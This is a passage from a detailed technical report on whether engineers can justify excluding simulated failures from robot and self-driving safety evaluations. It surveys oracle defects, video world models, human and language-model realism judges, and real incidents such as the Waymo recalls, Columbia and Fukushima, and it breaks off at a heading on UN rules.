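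In one RoboTwin task, the robot has to place an object on a stand. The oracle accepts the placement if the object is within 3 centimetres of the stand horizontally and the software has commanded the gripper to open. SimAudit made the robot hold a computer mouse 21 centimetres above the stand and send that command. The oracle reported success on the next step, with the mouse still in the gripper.

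SimAudit proposed 568 such cases across 142 tasks in RoboTwin 2.0, RoboCasa365 and RoboDojo. The oracle gave the predicted verdict in 183 of them. The image review rejected about two thirds of those 183, often because the situation could arise only if someone teleported an object into place. The rest contained 61 distinct defects. Two people confirmed all 61 and found no real defects in a sample of 50 rejected cases.

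| Cause | Example | False passes | False failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing condition | A "shake the bottle" task never tests for shaking | 17 | 0 |
| Unstated requirement | The oracle rejects a correctly placed digit 8 after a half turn | 0 | 15 |
| Indirect signal | The oracle reads the gripper command instead of the fingers | 10 | 6 |
| Loose geometry | A straw across the rim of a cup counts as inside it | 10 | 0 |
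| Verdict given too early | A stack of blocks passes while it is toppling | 3 | 0 |
| All causes | | 40 | 21 |

Only the 21 defects that cause false failures could justify an exclusion. RoboTwin has 20 defects that cause false passes and 11 that cause false failures, RoboCasa365 has 17 and 1, and RoboDojo has 3 and 9. A checker error is therefore a much more plausible reason to exclude a failure on RoboDojo than on RoboCasa365.

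The same work repaired the oracles and rescored the same runs of existing robot models. On RoboTwin, π₀.₅ had a success rate of 46.2%. The repaired oracles reversed 1.6% of its failures and 10.2% of its successes, which lowered the rate to 42.3%. Reviewing only the failures would have raised it to about 47.1%, further from the corrected figure. All five models tested on RoboTwin lost between 2.7 and 3.9 percentage points. All six models tested on RoboDojo gained, one by 9.1 points. The RoboDojo and RoboCasa365 figures cover only tasks with a known defect, so the effect on each whole benchmark would be smaller.

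A physics error can also cause the oracle to give a wrong verdict. In a task where the robot must press a bell, the simulator sometimes reported contact across an air gap of up to 2 centimetres, and the oracle counted this as success. After the repair, the X-VLA model's success rate on that task fell from 95% to 20%.

The repaired oracles measure physical contact instead of commands, test only what the instruction specifies, and require success to last one second. To check that the oracles had not become too strict, the researchers ran them on 1,233 expert demonstrations, and the oracles accepted them all. The researchers also ran the oracles on the situations that had exposed the 61 defects. The warehouse team could test a revised collision check in much the same way, using recorded collisions that it must still catch and brushes against boxes that it must ignore.

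Some automatic checks look reliable only because the simulation has no sensor noise. In *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?*, Bedi (2026) simulated a two-armed robot whose own success check often accepted failed runs. The robot had two tasks, passing a cube between its arms and inserting a peg. The check accepted 500 runs of each, of which 238 and 159 were failures. A program that read only the motion of the joints caught 97% of the false successes in the cube task and 65% in the peg task. A program that used the final camera image caught 99% and 94%. Bedi warns that the joint data differed between successes and failures by only about one part in a thousand, which a real robot's sensor noise would hide. The study also used a single random seed and a scripted controller, so a developer should not assume that either program would work as well on another robot.

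### Simulators that generate video

Some newer simulators replace the physics engine with a world model, a neural network that predicts what the robot's cameras will show next, given the current images and the robot's actions. The control program reacts to the predicted images, the network predicts the next ones, and a person or another AI model judges the resulting video. *GigaWorld-1* (2026), a study of how to build such models for testing robots, sets agreement with real-world success rates as its main target.

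A model that predicts only video has no explicit masses or contact forces, so the monitors described above lack the data they need. It also keeps no fixed list of objects. A worker could disappear between two frames, which would turn a collision into a pass, or appear from nowhere and cause a false failure. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of ways to verify robot performance, calls the property that matters here "outcome preservation", meaning that the generated run ends in the same success or failure as the real one would. It warns of errors that make the robot look better than it is.

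In *DreamTrue* (2026), the baseline models often showed a robot completing the task after it had in fact missed its grip. A line fitted to their results gives a predicted success rate of about 18% when the reference simulator gives 10%, but nearly matches the reference at high success rates. Extra training cut the average error from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points and almost removed the overall bias, but an error of 7 points is still large for a safety evaluation.

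*World Models Dream of Success* (2026) also tries to make world models more sensitive to failure. Late in a run, recall rose from 53% to 70% with false positives held at 10%. The test runs were in the training data, so the improvement may not carry over to new runs.

The AI model that judges the video can also introduce false successes. *RoboWorld* (2026) found its judge more lenient than people. GPT-4o sometimes gave a success or near-success score to videos in which almost nothing in the scene had changed.

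A world model may correctly predict that a robot will fail but show the wrong kind of failure. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *WorldFailBench*, compared seven world models with RoboTwin, which they used as the reference instead of a physical robot. They sorted failures into bad plans, such as reaching for the wrong object, and bad execution, such as dropping the right one. The world models' rates for each kind were off by 16 to 34 percentage points on average, while a second set of RoboTwin runs differed from the first by about 6. When one robot model had to sort blocks by size, it failed to grasp the small block in 66% of the reference runs. In videos from a world model called DreamDojo, that figure was 6% and most of the failures happened when the robot put a block down, so an engineer working from those videos would try to fix the wrong part of the task.

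World models also tend to miss the point at which a robot starts to fail. Zhang and colleagues tested seven world models on 60 pairs of similar scenes, chosen because the robot's success rate in a reference simulator differed by at least 30 percentage points within each pair. The world models understated the difference in 400 of 420 comparisons (95%). For example, turning a bottle by a further 20 degrees cut the success rate in the reference simulator from 100% to 0%. Only two of the seven world models predicted a drop, of 20 points, and four predicted a rise. Choosing pairs with large differences makes understatement more likely for any imperfect model, but repeat runs of the reference simulator reproduced the differences almost exactly.

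Evidence from physical robots is more encouraging. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) used a world model trained on failures as well as successes to predict the results of six robot models, each in the same 90 physical sessions. The predicted and real success rates had a correlation of 0.983. That supports using such a world model to rank robot models, but the correlation compares only six pairs of averages and would be just as high if every predicted rate were 20 percentage points too high. The world model also received the actions that the robot had taken in the real session. A robot that reaches for the same cup three times has probably missed it twice, so the actions may have revealed some of the outcomes.

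If the warehouse collision did not recur in a world model, the team would still have little reason to exclude it from the evaluation. The collision depends on a few centimetres of stopping distance, and the tested models were least reliable when a small change in the scene decided the outcome.

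## How people judge whether a simulated failure is realistic

When automatic checks don't settle a case, a reviewer may watch the recording and decide whether the failure looks realistic. Lambertenghi and colleagues, in their review of 235 studies, use "realism" for resemblance to real scenes or behaviour, and "fidelity" for how accurately a model represents selected properties. The reviewer is judging realism in this sense. A simulated warehouse could look exactly like the real one and still have the wrong friction value for the floor. The warehouse collision depends on friction, which a reviewer can't see.

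### Fifty people in simulated cars

For *How does Simulation-based Testing for Self-driving Cars match Human Perception?* (2023), Birchler, Kombarabettu Mohammed and colleagues recruited 50 people, 37 of them from computer science. The participants watched self-driving cars in two simulators, BeamNG.tech and CARLA, first on a screen, then from outside the car through a virtual-reality headset, and then from the driver's seat. In each view they saw a warm-up drive, a drive on a clear road and a drive with obstacles. In CARLA, they then repeated the drives while controlling the car's speed from a keyboard. They rated the safety of every drive except the warm-ups from 1 to 5.

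The automatic oracle counted a drive as a failure if the car left its lane. The second column below gives the chance that a randomly chosen rating from the first group is higher than a randomly chosen rating from the second, with ties counted as half. If the groups did not differ, this would be 50%.

| Comparison | First group rated safer | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Passing and failing drives | 66% | 6 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
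| Failing drives without and with obstacles | 71% | 4 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
| Passing drives without and with obstacles | 56% | 0.06 |
| With and without control of the speed | 60% | 0.013 |
| With and without the headset | 47% | 0.16 |

The p-values are only a rough guide, because the calculation treats all ratings as independent and each participant gave about 15.

People agreed with the oracle more often than not, but the agreement was weak. They worried much more about a car leaving its lane when there was something to hit, although the oracle gives the same verdict either way. Birchler and colleagues also show a car that runs a red light and passes because it stays in its lane. A human reviewer can help catch wrong verdicts like this.

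How safe participants felt also depended on things that had little to do with the car's driving. They felt safer when they could control the speed, even though the car still steered itself and sometimes crashed. They took these drives last, so practice may explain part of the effect. One participant rated a drive very unsafe in "anticipation of bad happening" at a roundabout where earlier drives had gone wrong. Another wrote that when the car mounted the pavement, "there was no sound, so it felt not as bad".

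Birchler and colleagues asked participants to rate realism only once per simulator, after the drives, so the study has no realism rating for any individual failure. However, participants' written reasons show what they paid attention to. The researchers assigned 141 category labels to 100 comments. Of these labels, 46 concerned the look of the cars, landscape and other objects, and 18 concerned immersion, such as the feeling of sitting in the driver's seat. Only 27 concerned how things moved or crashed, the category that matters most in an argument about brakes. Participants aged 18 to 30 gave realism ratings 17% higher than older participants did, although a failure's chance of happening on a real road doesn't depend on the reviewer's age.

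Viewers can mistake a modelling error for a driving error. According to Birchler and colleagues, the simulated speed bumps in BeamNG had sharp edges that damaged the car even at reasonable speeds, whereas real bumps are rounded. That defect might justify excluding a failure. But several participants blamed the car for taking the bumps too fast, and no one mentioned the bumps' shape in the published comments on that drive. Participants were asked about safety, though, so some may have noticed the shape without saying so.

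### Engineers' distrust and trust

For *A Study on the Challenges of Using Robotics Simulators for Testing* (2020), Afzal, Katz and colleagues surveyed 82 robot developers in November 2019. About 85% had used simulation for testing, but 28 had decided against using it on some project. Of those 28, 15 said simulation was not realistic or accurate enough, and 15 said they lacked time or resources. Some developers also gave distrust of simulation as a reason they had never tried to automate their simulated tests.

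Some of the complaints were too general to help justify excluding a failure. One developer found simulation not realistic enough to model the task and preferred the real robot. Another said the model had no tyres and so misrepresented cornering and hard acceleration or braking at higher speeds. A colleague could check this second complaint and use it to identify which runs are doubtful and why. General distrust applies to every run, including the passes, so a team that discounts collisions because its simulator is too crude can't then rely on the thousands of runs without one.

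The engineers at ANYbotics were far more trusting. For *Bridging Research and Practice in Simulation-based Testing of Industrial Robot Navigation Systems*, eight of them answered a questionnaire about Surrealist, the test generator that their company had used for six months. Five came from the navigation team, and the others worked on locomotion, perception and verification. Seven had more than three years of professional experience in robotics. On scales from 1 to 5, they gave the generated tests an average of 4.3 for realism and relevance and 3.6 for difficulty. (A summary in the same paper gives 4.5 for realism, but elsewhere that figure is the score for how little the sim-to-real gap worried them.)

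These ratings come from a small group with an interest in the tool. Only three of the eight had used it, and the other five knew it from presentations and discussions. All eight watched a 14-minute video about the project before answering. They rated the tests as a whole, so the average could be 4.3 even if a few tests were impossible.

Even these engineers would not replace physical tests with realism ratings. One would retest on the real robot to verify its behaviour. Another wanted physical tests to find unforeseen interactions and the limits of the robot's onboard computer. Most found the simulated results very valuable for deciding which physical tests to run first. Using the results this way is safer than using them to decide which failures to discard.

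### The problem with familiar failures

One of the ANYbotics engineers said that every real failure he had seen had already turned up in Surrealist. But engineers found two new types of failure during field tests of the company's released software, and the team had Surrealist tests built to target them only afterwards. Once a simulator has reproduced a failure, people can easily misremember it as one that appeared in simulation first. A colleague said that simulated tests had reflected problems "observed later in the real world". That is better evidence of realism because the simulation came first, but the study gives no count of how often this happened.

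Engineers have good reason to keep a simulated failure in the evaluation if they recognise it from a real robot, but not recognising it is a very poor reason to exclude it. Suppose a worker steps out suddenly once in a million aisle crossings, as in the first section. An engineer who has watched 50,000 crossings has a 95% chance of never having seen it happen. If he started out thinking it equally likely that the event is impossible or that it happens at this rate, not having seen it should raise his probability that it is impossible from 50% to only 51%.

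Judging a failure's realism by its familiarity is a bigger problem with automatic test generators, because developers use them to find failures that nobody has thought of. A reviewer who kept only familiar failures would discard these. All eight ANYbotics engineers rated Surrealist, one such generator, effective or very effective at finding previously unknown problems.

### Agreement between reviewers

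A team could ask several people and exclude a failure only if they agree. Researchers often measure such agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they agree completely. In *WAM-Sim0.1* (2026), 15 experts in automated driving compared computer-generated videos of 60 driving scenarios, without knowing which system had made them, and chose the ones they preferred. Their agreement was very high, with a kappa between 0.86 and 0.97, but they were not asked whether the events could happen.

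Judging whether traffic behaves sensibly may be harder. In *Text2Scenario* (2025), human judges rated 23 generated scenarios on this, with an intraclass correlation (another measure of agreement) of 0.76. The paper attributes the disagreement to differences in driving experience, which led some judges to accept behaviour that others found illogical. The two statistics are not directly comparable, and neither measures accuracy. Reviewers who have all worked only in the same test hall can agree and still be wrong, because they may share the same mistaken assumptions.

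The design of a survey also affects what its ratings show. *From Particles to Perils* (2026) had 30 licensed drivers rate how realistic the surrounding vehicles' paths were in 12 videos of simulated safety violations. A high rating therefore doesn't show whether the tested car would have failed in reality. Participants had to explain only ratings below neutral, which probably discouraged low ratings because they took more work.

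People can also judge a simulated scene equivalent to a real one even if the system under test responds to them differently. *Search-based Testing of Vision Language Models for In-Car Scene Understanding* (2026) tested an AI model that interprets images of a car's interior. The researchers recreated 53 simulated scenes in a real vehicle, and three annotators checked whether each pair showed the same situation. For 89% of the features compared, the model was right in both versions or wrong in both. For the other 11%, it was right in only one. The 89% includes features the model got right in both versions, so it doesn't show how many of the errors in simulation also occurred with the real images.

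### Language models as judges of realism

A language model can review thousands of scenarios at low cost, and researchers have tested whether it can identify the realistic ones. *A Tool for Benchmarking Large Language Models' Robustness* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) presents DriveRLR, a program that describes driving scenarios in words and prompts a model several times to judge whether each is realistic. The scenarios came from DeepScenario, a dataset whose makers had imposed realism constraints, so the researchers counted "realistic" as the correct answer for every scenario.

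| Model | Scenarios judged realistic | Robustness score (−5 to 20) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 61% | 10.7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 80% | 12.4 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 74% | 12.9 |

If the labels are right, GPT-5 failed to recognise 39% of the realistic scenarios. A reviewer with that error rate would dismiss about 8 of the 20 real failures in the 10,000-run example from the second section. In an evaluation that reported no failures, the same error rate would raise the upper bound on the failure rate from 3 to 4.9 in 10,000. These figures are only illustrative, because the DeepScenario scenarios were not selected as failures and newer models may do better.

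The test also can't show whether a model recognises an unrealistic scenario, because a program that answered "realistic" every time would get a perfect score. Nobody rated the scenarios by hand or tried them on a road, so some of GPT-5's objections may have been correct.

The robustness score is higher when a model gives consistent, confident answers after DriveRLR alters a scenario, for example by increasing a vehicle's position value by 1%. How far this moves the vehicle depends on where the map's origin is. A vehicle 300 metres from the origin would move three metres, which could put it in the next lane. A model might then be right to change its answer.

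The models' rankings also changed between experiments. In *Reality Bites* (2024), which used 576 scenarios, GPT-3.5 was the most robust of three models and Mistral-7B the least. In the 2025 results, the newer Mistral model came first and GPT-5 last. GPT-5's score also varied by road, from 16.9 on one to 7.2 on another. A team would therefore have to test the exact model it planned to use, on its own kind of scenario.

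Models that judge video can also make the opposite mistake and accept too much. *WMEval* (2026) compared an AI judge with three people on 126 videos, scoring how well each scene matched its description. The judge ranked the five video sources in the same order as the people, except for one swapped adjacent pair. But it gave the two weakest sources much higher scores, 0.73 and 0.78, than the people did, 0.51 and 0.52. If sources had to score above 0.7 to be accepted, all five would pass using the AI judge's scores, but only three would pass using the human scores.

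Visual judges also have trouble with distances, and the judgment in the warehouse case depends on distances. *DriveJudge* (2026) found that AI models asked to score driving directly missed violations because they represented space poorly.

### How often reviewers dismiss real failures

None of these studies measures how often reviewers dismiss simulated failures that later prove real, so the 30% in the second section's example remains an assumption. The studies also don't test how a reviewer's knowledge or interests affect the decision. A reviewer who knows that the physical robot has never hit anyone may find a simulated collision far-fetched, and may find the same recording plausible after an accident. The team also has an incentive to exclude failures. Both are reasons to have independent people review the failures without knowing what result the team needs, but the studies don't show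 how large the bias is.

Researchers could use existing data to measure the dismissal rate, the share of real failures that reviewers would exclude as unrealistic. For example, in Stocco and colleagues' model-car experiment, 22 of the 32 simulated failures with adversarial images recurred on the physical track. Reviewers could watch the simulated laps without knowing the physical results and say which failures they would exclude. Their answers would also show what share of the false alarms they keep. The sample is small, though. A reviewer who dismissed none of the 22 real failures could still have a true dismissal rate of up to 13%, at 95% confidence.

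## Field faults and accidents compared with earlier predictions

No study has measured how often reviewers dismiss real failures as unrealistic, but known faults and accidents provide indirect evidence. Nobody disputes that these happened, so researchers can check whether a simulation had shown the problem, or could have.

### Old bugs in simple simulators

Two studies of old bugs suggest that most faults in robot software can show up without a sophisticated simulator, though developers sometimes dismiss a simulated failure because the simulator is crude. The earlier study, by Sotiropoulos and colleagues (2017), examined 33 bugs in the navigation software of Mana, an experimental robot for rough terrain. *The virtual lands of Oz* (Robert, Sotiropoulos and colleagues, 2020) reports that only one of the 33 needs a high-fidelity simulator. That bug involves mechanical vibration, which the simulation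 left out.

In *Crashing simulated planes is cheap* (2018), Timperley, Afzal and colleagues looked at 228 bugs that developers had fixed in ArduPilot, an open-source autopilot for drones, model aircraft and small ground vehicles. They expected most of the bugs to be impractical to reproduce in simulation, but found that most were practical to reproduce.

| What it takes to trigger or observe the bug | Bugs | Share |
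|---|---|---|
| Particular physical hardware | 10 | 4% |
| Several events at the same time | 13 | 6% |
| Wind, obstacles or other surroundings | 22 | 10% |
| A particular configuration of the software | 81 | 36% |

At least 183 of the 228 bugs (80%) need none of the conditions in the first three groups, even if those groups don't overlap. Bugs in the last group can be simulated, but a team has to test many configurations to find them.

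One of these bugs affected a copter with a parachute. If the operator sent the parachute command while the motors were locked, the copter unlocked them and spun one up, because a single statement was missing from the code. A simulator with a very poor wind model would still show this fault correctly, because the fault lies in how the software handles commands. A developer who blames a failure on a crude simulator therefore has to explain how the crudeness caused that particular failure.

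There are reasons to doubt the 80% figure. Two researchers classified the bugs mainly by reading the code changes. They disagreed on more than 150 of about 1,600 labels, and a third person settled those. Timperley and colleagues describe only three bugs that they triggered and detected with their own testing tool. For many of the bugs, they also couldn't tell whether developers had first found them in the field or in simulation. ArduPilot's developers run simulated tests on every code change, and any bug they catch that way must be reproducible in simulation.

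Both studies also concern recall rather than precision. A simulator could reproduce every known fault and still produce ten false alarms for each one. The results are a good reason not to ignore all failures from a crude simulator, but they don't show that any particular failure is real.

### A weeding robot in virtual and real fields

Robert and colleagues studied both questions using Oz, a 120-kilogram robot that pulls weeding tools between rows of vegetables. Its French maker, Naïo Technologies, had built a simulator but thought it too unrealistic for serious testing, and usually ran only one simulated mission before taking the robot to a field. The researchers instead generated many random virtual fields and compared the failures in simulation with those from five of Naïo's field sessions.

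| Problem | Field tests | Simulation | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| U-turns that lead into the wrong row or at a bad angle | Yes | Yes | Real |
| U-turns that take up too much space | No | Yes | Real |
| Bad guesses about direction after losing sight of the plants | Yes | Yes | Real |
| Slow alignment at the start of a row | Yes | Yes, after a change to the oracle | Real |
| Seeing one marker stake as two | Yes | No | Real |
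| Skidding and stopping outside the field | Yes | No | Real |
| Missing the end of a row | Not in these sessions | Yes | Undiagnosed |
| Stopping late after an error | No | Yes | Spurious |
| Speeding on downward slopes | No | Yes | Spurious |

Four of the six problems with a known cause in simulation were real. Two other real problems did not appear in simulation. One of the four, the faulty U-turn, accounted for 15 of the 23 navigation failures that Naïo's operators had noted in the field. It was easy to trigger in the random virtual fields, but it had not appeared in the single simulated mission. Naïo eventually rewrote the whole function.

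The robot was supposed to stay within 1.5 metres of the end of the row during U-turns, but in simulation it sometimes went further. Nobody had reported this in the field, perhaps because the operators didn't measure the turns. Naïo confirmed the problem by examining the software's turn planning, which left too little margin. The company then changed the robot's conditions of use to allow more space. The lack of field reports would have been a poor reason to exclude this failure, because the field tests had no check that could detect it.

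An unrealistic scenario can also expose a real fault. The virtual ground was rougher than most real fields, so the robot's laser often missed the plants, and the robot estimated the wrong direction and drove into them. In real fields, the same estimation method failed for other reasons, such as a long gap where plants hadn't grown. A reviewer who excluded the simulated collisions because the ground was too rough would have discarded good evidence about the method.

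The late stops were a false alarm. They happened after three kinds of error, but only on some runs, so the researchers suspected a timing fault in the robot's software. After further analysis with Naïo, they traced the delays to the simulator's own scripts, which is a sound basis for excluding those failures. But they blamed the speeding on the simplified physics and switched off the speed check, so the tests could no longer catch a real speeding fault either.

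These counts are of problems, not failed runs. Robert and colleagues couldn't review every failed run with Naïo, and some may have had other, spurious causes. Engineers also patched the field software between sessions.

### Collisions that Waymo counted although they never happened

When a person supervises a robot, their interventions can prevent accidents that would otherwise appear in the physical record. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) therefore counts collisions that would probably have happened if the human driver had not intervened. The data cover about 6.1 million miles around Phoenix, Arizona, nearly all driven in 2019 with a trained driver ready to take over. Only 65,000 miles had nobody behind the wheel.

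For each takeover, Waymo estimated what its car would have done if the driver hadn't intervened:

1. It fed the recorded sensor data to the software version that had been running in the car and simulated the car's path.
2. It checked whether that path overlapped with the recorded positions of other road users.
3. If it did, a model of human behaviour estimated how the other person would have braked or swerved in response.
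4. If the two still touched, Waymo counted a contact and estimated its severity.

More than 99.9% of takeovers produced no simulated contact. The rest had a large effect on the results.

| Severity | Actual | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| No injury expected | 14 | 16 |
| Some risk of injury, no airbag | 1 | 8 |
| Airbag deployed or expected to deploy | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 18 | 29 |

Waymo's cars physically touched something 20 times, but only 18 of these were counted as actual contacts. In the other two, the driver had taken over before the impact, and Schwall and colleagues counted the simulated version because it showed a worse collision without the takeover. Excluding the 27 contacts that occurred only in simulation would have lowered the contact rate from nearly eight per million miles to just over three. It would also have removed the most severe collision in the data, in which a car turned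 left across the Waymo vehicle's path.

These simulated collisions are more credible than the one in the warehouse because the situations occurred on real roads and the simulation replaced only the few seconds after the takeover. Nobody could object that the scenarios were impossible or outside the intended conditions of use, but it is still uncertain how the Waymo car and the other road users would have behaved without the takeover.

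Whether a simulated collision stays in the data can depend on how the simulation models other drivers. Schwall and colleagues describe a Waymo car that slows for a pedestrian. Its driver sees that the pedestrian isn't crossing and speeds up again. If the simulated car slows down but the vehicle behind follows its recorded path, the two overlap. Waymo's model instead has the following driver brake, as a real driver probably would, which may remove the contact. In another case, a car was coming the wrong way late at night. Waymo assumed that its driver was impaired or very tired and wouldn't swerve, so the contact stayed in the data, with an impact speed of 29 miles an hour.

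The model gives one response for each situation, although some real drivers react more slowly than others. If a situation would end in a crash three times in ten, simulating only a typical response can show no crash. Schwall and colleagues mention probabilistic outcomes as an alternative and acknowledge that better models may change some results.

*Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) calls this exercise a simulated deployment, meant to estimate how the system would perform without a driver. According to *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022), Waymo also compares simulated results with test-track results for the same software each time it prepares for driverless operation in a new set of conditions.

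On its safety data page, Waymo now counts actual crashes that it has reported to NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, over 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. These trips have no driver to take over, so the figures don't need correcting for driver takeovers. The page also lists its exclusions, such as crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo vehicle and crashes in which it was legally parked. Waymo excludes these because the police data it uses for comparison with human drivers also leave them out.

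The warehouse team should check whether its own collision-free record has the same problem. If a supervisor in the test hall pressed the stop button whenever the robot came close to someone, months without a collision are little evidence of how the robot brakes.

### Recalls after unusual events

Some recent robotaxi crashes involved events that a reviewer might well have called unrealistic. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. Its software misclassified the crash as a side impact, and the car then pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres). Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles and estimated that a similar crash with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles.

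An event that rare can look negligible in a test campaign. But at Cruise's estimated rate, a fleet would have between 3 and 27 such crashes over the distance that Waymo's fleet has since driven without a human driver. Cruise's recall report describes a fault that the crash revealed and mentions no earlier simulated failure of this kind.

In November 2023, the news site The Intercept reported on internal Cruise documents about a hazard separate from the dragging. The documents show that Cruise, after simulating encounters with children, could not rule out that a driverless car might have hit a child. They also show that Cruise recorded this result in a safety assessment, so the report isn't evidence that the company excluded it.

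In December 2023, two Waymo cars in Phoenix hit the same pickup truck within minutes of each other. A tow truck was pulling the pickup backwards at an angle across two lanes, and Waymo's software wrongly predicted where it would go. Nobody was hurt, and Waymo recalled the software in 444 vehicles in February 2024. In a simulator, a pickup moving this way would look like a mistake in the scenario. Waymo does not indicate in its public account that a simulation had shown the problem before the crashes.

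In May 2025, Waymo issued another recall, covering the software in 1,212 vehicles, after 16 minor collisions with gates, chains and similar barriers between 2022 and 2024. A chain across a driveway is not unusual, but it is thin and easy to leave out of a simulated street. The public recall documents again describe collisions on the road and no earlier ones in simulation.

The event closest to the warehouse example happened near a school in Santa Monica, California, in January 2026. A child ran into the road from behind a double-parked vehicle, and a Waymo car braked from about 17 miles an hour but hit the child at just under 6. The child had minor injuries, and NHTSA opened an investigation. Waymo cited a model in which an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 miles an hour. The company ran that calculation after the collision, so it isn't evidence that earlier tests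 had predicted such a collision.

None of these cases shows that a developer wrongly excluded a simulated failure. The developer may never have simulated the event, the simulated car may have passed, or it may have failed and someone dismissed the result. Each possibility calls for a different remedy, but only the developer's internal test records could show which one happened.

### The damage prediction before the loss of Columbia

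Other branches of engineering have better documented cases. On 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the space shuttle Columbia's fuel tank during launch and hit the left wing. Engineers had about two weeks to judge the damage before the shuttle returned. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board described the engineers' reasoning in the first volume of its report (2003).

The engineers used a model called Crater to estimate the damage to the tiles that protect the shuttle from heat. It predicted a hole deeper than the tiles, which would have exposed the aluminium underneath. The engineers discounted this prediction because Crater had predicted deeper holes than the real ones in tests with small projectiles, and because it ignored a denser, stronger layer at the bottom of each tile.

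Both points were true, but the tests had used pieces of about 3 cubic inches, and the engineers estimated the foam at 1,920 cubic inches, 640 times as large. They had no evidence that Crater still overestimated damage at that size, so they had good reason to distrust its prediction but not to assume that the true damage was smaller.

A second calculation concerned the wing's leading edge, which is made of reinforced carbon. A model calibrated with ice predicted that an impact at more than 15 degrees would go through it. In one of the engineers' scenarios, the foam hit it at 21 degrees. Because foam is less dense than ice, they judged that it wouldn't break through at that angle. Some of them were uncomfortable with this, but they did no further analysis of the leading edge. They also asked for images of the wing in orbit, but managers didn't pursue the requests.

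Columbia broke up on 1 February 2003, killing all seven astronauts. The Board concluded that the foam had made a hole in the leading edge. In a test after the accident, a similar piece of foam punched a hole about 16 inches (40 centimetres) across in a leading-edge panel.

Crater's prediction concerned the tiles, but the fatal hole was in the leading edge, so the engineers did not ignore a correct prediction, as people often say they did. They may have been right to discount the tile result. Their clearer mistake was accepting the difference between foam and ice as a reason for safety without testing foam on a panel. The warehouse team would make a similar mistake if it blamed the collision on the simulated brakes without measuring the real ones.

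The comparison is limited because the Columbia engineers had little time to assess a single impact on a vehicle already in space, and they could not repeat it. A robot team can usually delay deployment and run more tests. The shuttle models also predicted damage to materials, whereas a robot simulator has to predict how software reacts to its surroundings.

### The tsunami calculation at Fukushima

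In 2002, a Japanese government panel concluded that a major tsunami earthquake could occur anywhere along the Japan Trench, off the country's east coast. In 2008, engineers at the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) took a model of an 1896 earthquake, moved its source south to the sea off Fukushima, and calculated that the tsunami would reach 15.7 metres on the southern side of the company's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. The plant's safety assessment at the time assumed 5.7 metres, and the ground around reactors 1 to 4 was 10 metres above the reference sea level.

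According to the interim report (2011) of the Japanese government's Investigation Committee on the accident, managers regarded the result as hypothetical because the engineers had placed the earthquake where no such event was on record. A seawall would also have taken about four years and cost tens of billions of yen. In July 2008 the managers decided to ask the Japan Society of Civil Engineers to study the assumptions, and kept the existing standard in the meantime.

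That study was still unfinished on 11 March 2011, when the tsunami flooded the area around reactors 1 to 4 to a height of up to about 15.5 metres. The flooding disabled most of the plant's emergency power, and three reactors melted down.

TEPCO's managers asked for more research on the calculation, which was reasonable, but took no temporary precautions while they waited. People near the plant were no better protected than if the managers had formally rejected it. A robot developer could similarly mark a simulated collision as "under review", leave it out of the reported count, and put the robots into use.

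The close match between 15.7 and 15.5 metres makes the calculation look more accurate than it was. The real earthquake had a magnitude of 9, far larger than the one in the model, and the water came from a wider front. In a 2022 case about the state's liability, Japan's Supreme Court found that a seawall designed for the calculated tsunami would probably not have kept the real one out. The calculation still identified a real danger despite assuming the wrong earthquake, much as the Oz tests exposed a real fault although their virtual fields were too rough. Robot makers can learn sooner whether they were wrong, because a fleet of robots meets its rare situations far more often than a nuclear plant meets a natural hazard that may come once in centuries.

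### Why accident reports can't give an error rate

The predictions dismissed before Columbia and Fukushima are famous because disasters followed. When engineers correctly dismiss a prediction, there is no accident to investigate, so a collection of accident reports will make dismissals look much more dangerous than they usually are.

Suppose a company excludes 1,000 simulated failures, 50 of them wrongly, and one of those 50 later leads to an accident. Investigators will find a warning that engineers had dismissed. They will probably not look at the 950 correct exclusions, or at the 49 wrong ones that haven't hurt anyone yet. If the company had excluded only 60 failures, 50 of them wrongly, the accident report could look the same, even though 83% of the exclusions would have been wrong instead of 5%.

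After an accident, investigators also know which prediction to look for. TEPCO's engineers made another calculation in 2008, using a model of the 869 earthquake, and got a tsunami height of about 9 metres, which was below the level of the ground around the reactors. After the disaster, the higher figure drew more attention. A company that runs thousands of simulations will nearly always have one that resembles a later accident, even if nobody could have picked it out beforehand.

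Public bug records can also understate how often a fault occurs and how much harm it does. *A study on software bugs in unmanned aircraft systems* examined reported bugs in ArduPilot and PX4, another widely used drone autopilot. Mishandled sensor readings were the leading cause of crashes due to bugs. When the researchers studied these sensor bugs in simulation, they found that the records had understated both their frequency and their harm. A developer who excluded simulated sensor failures because few users had reported any would have relied on incomplete records.

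A developer can keep a complete list of excluded and unexplained failures and compare it with later field reports. Unlike an accident file, this list includes the dismissals that caused no harm, and it can be used for machines already in use, without the planned paired experiments described earlier. The Oz study contains a small example. In two simulated runs, the robot drove more than a metre and a half past the end of a row, apparently without noticing that the row had ended. This didn't happen in any of the five field sessions, which typically gave only an hour or two of testing each. Naïo later saw the robot miss the end of a row in the field in a few cases. Nobody had yet found the cause, but Robert and colleagues had left the problem open instead of calling it spurious, so they could connect it with the later reports.

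## What regulations and standards let a developer exclude

A company that wants to sell an automated vehicle or a robot usually has to convince a regulator or an outside assessor that the machine is safe. The rules they apply affect exclusions in two ways. Some set conditions that a simulator must meet before its results count as evidence. Others limit which collisions a vehicle must be able to avoid, so a developer can sometimes exclude a collision that everyone agrees could happen.

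### The UN rules of June 2026

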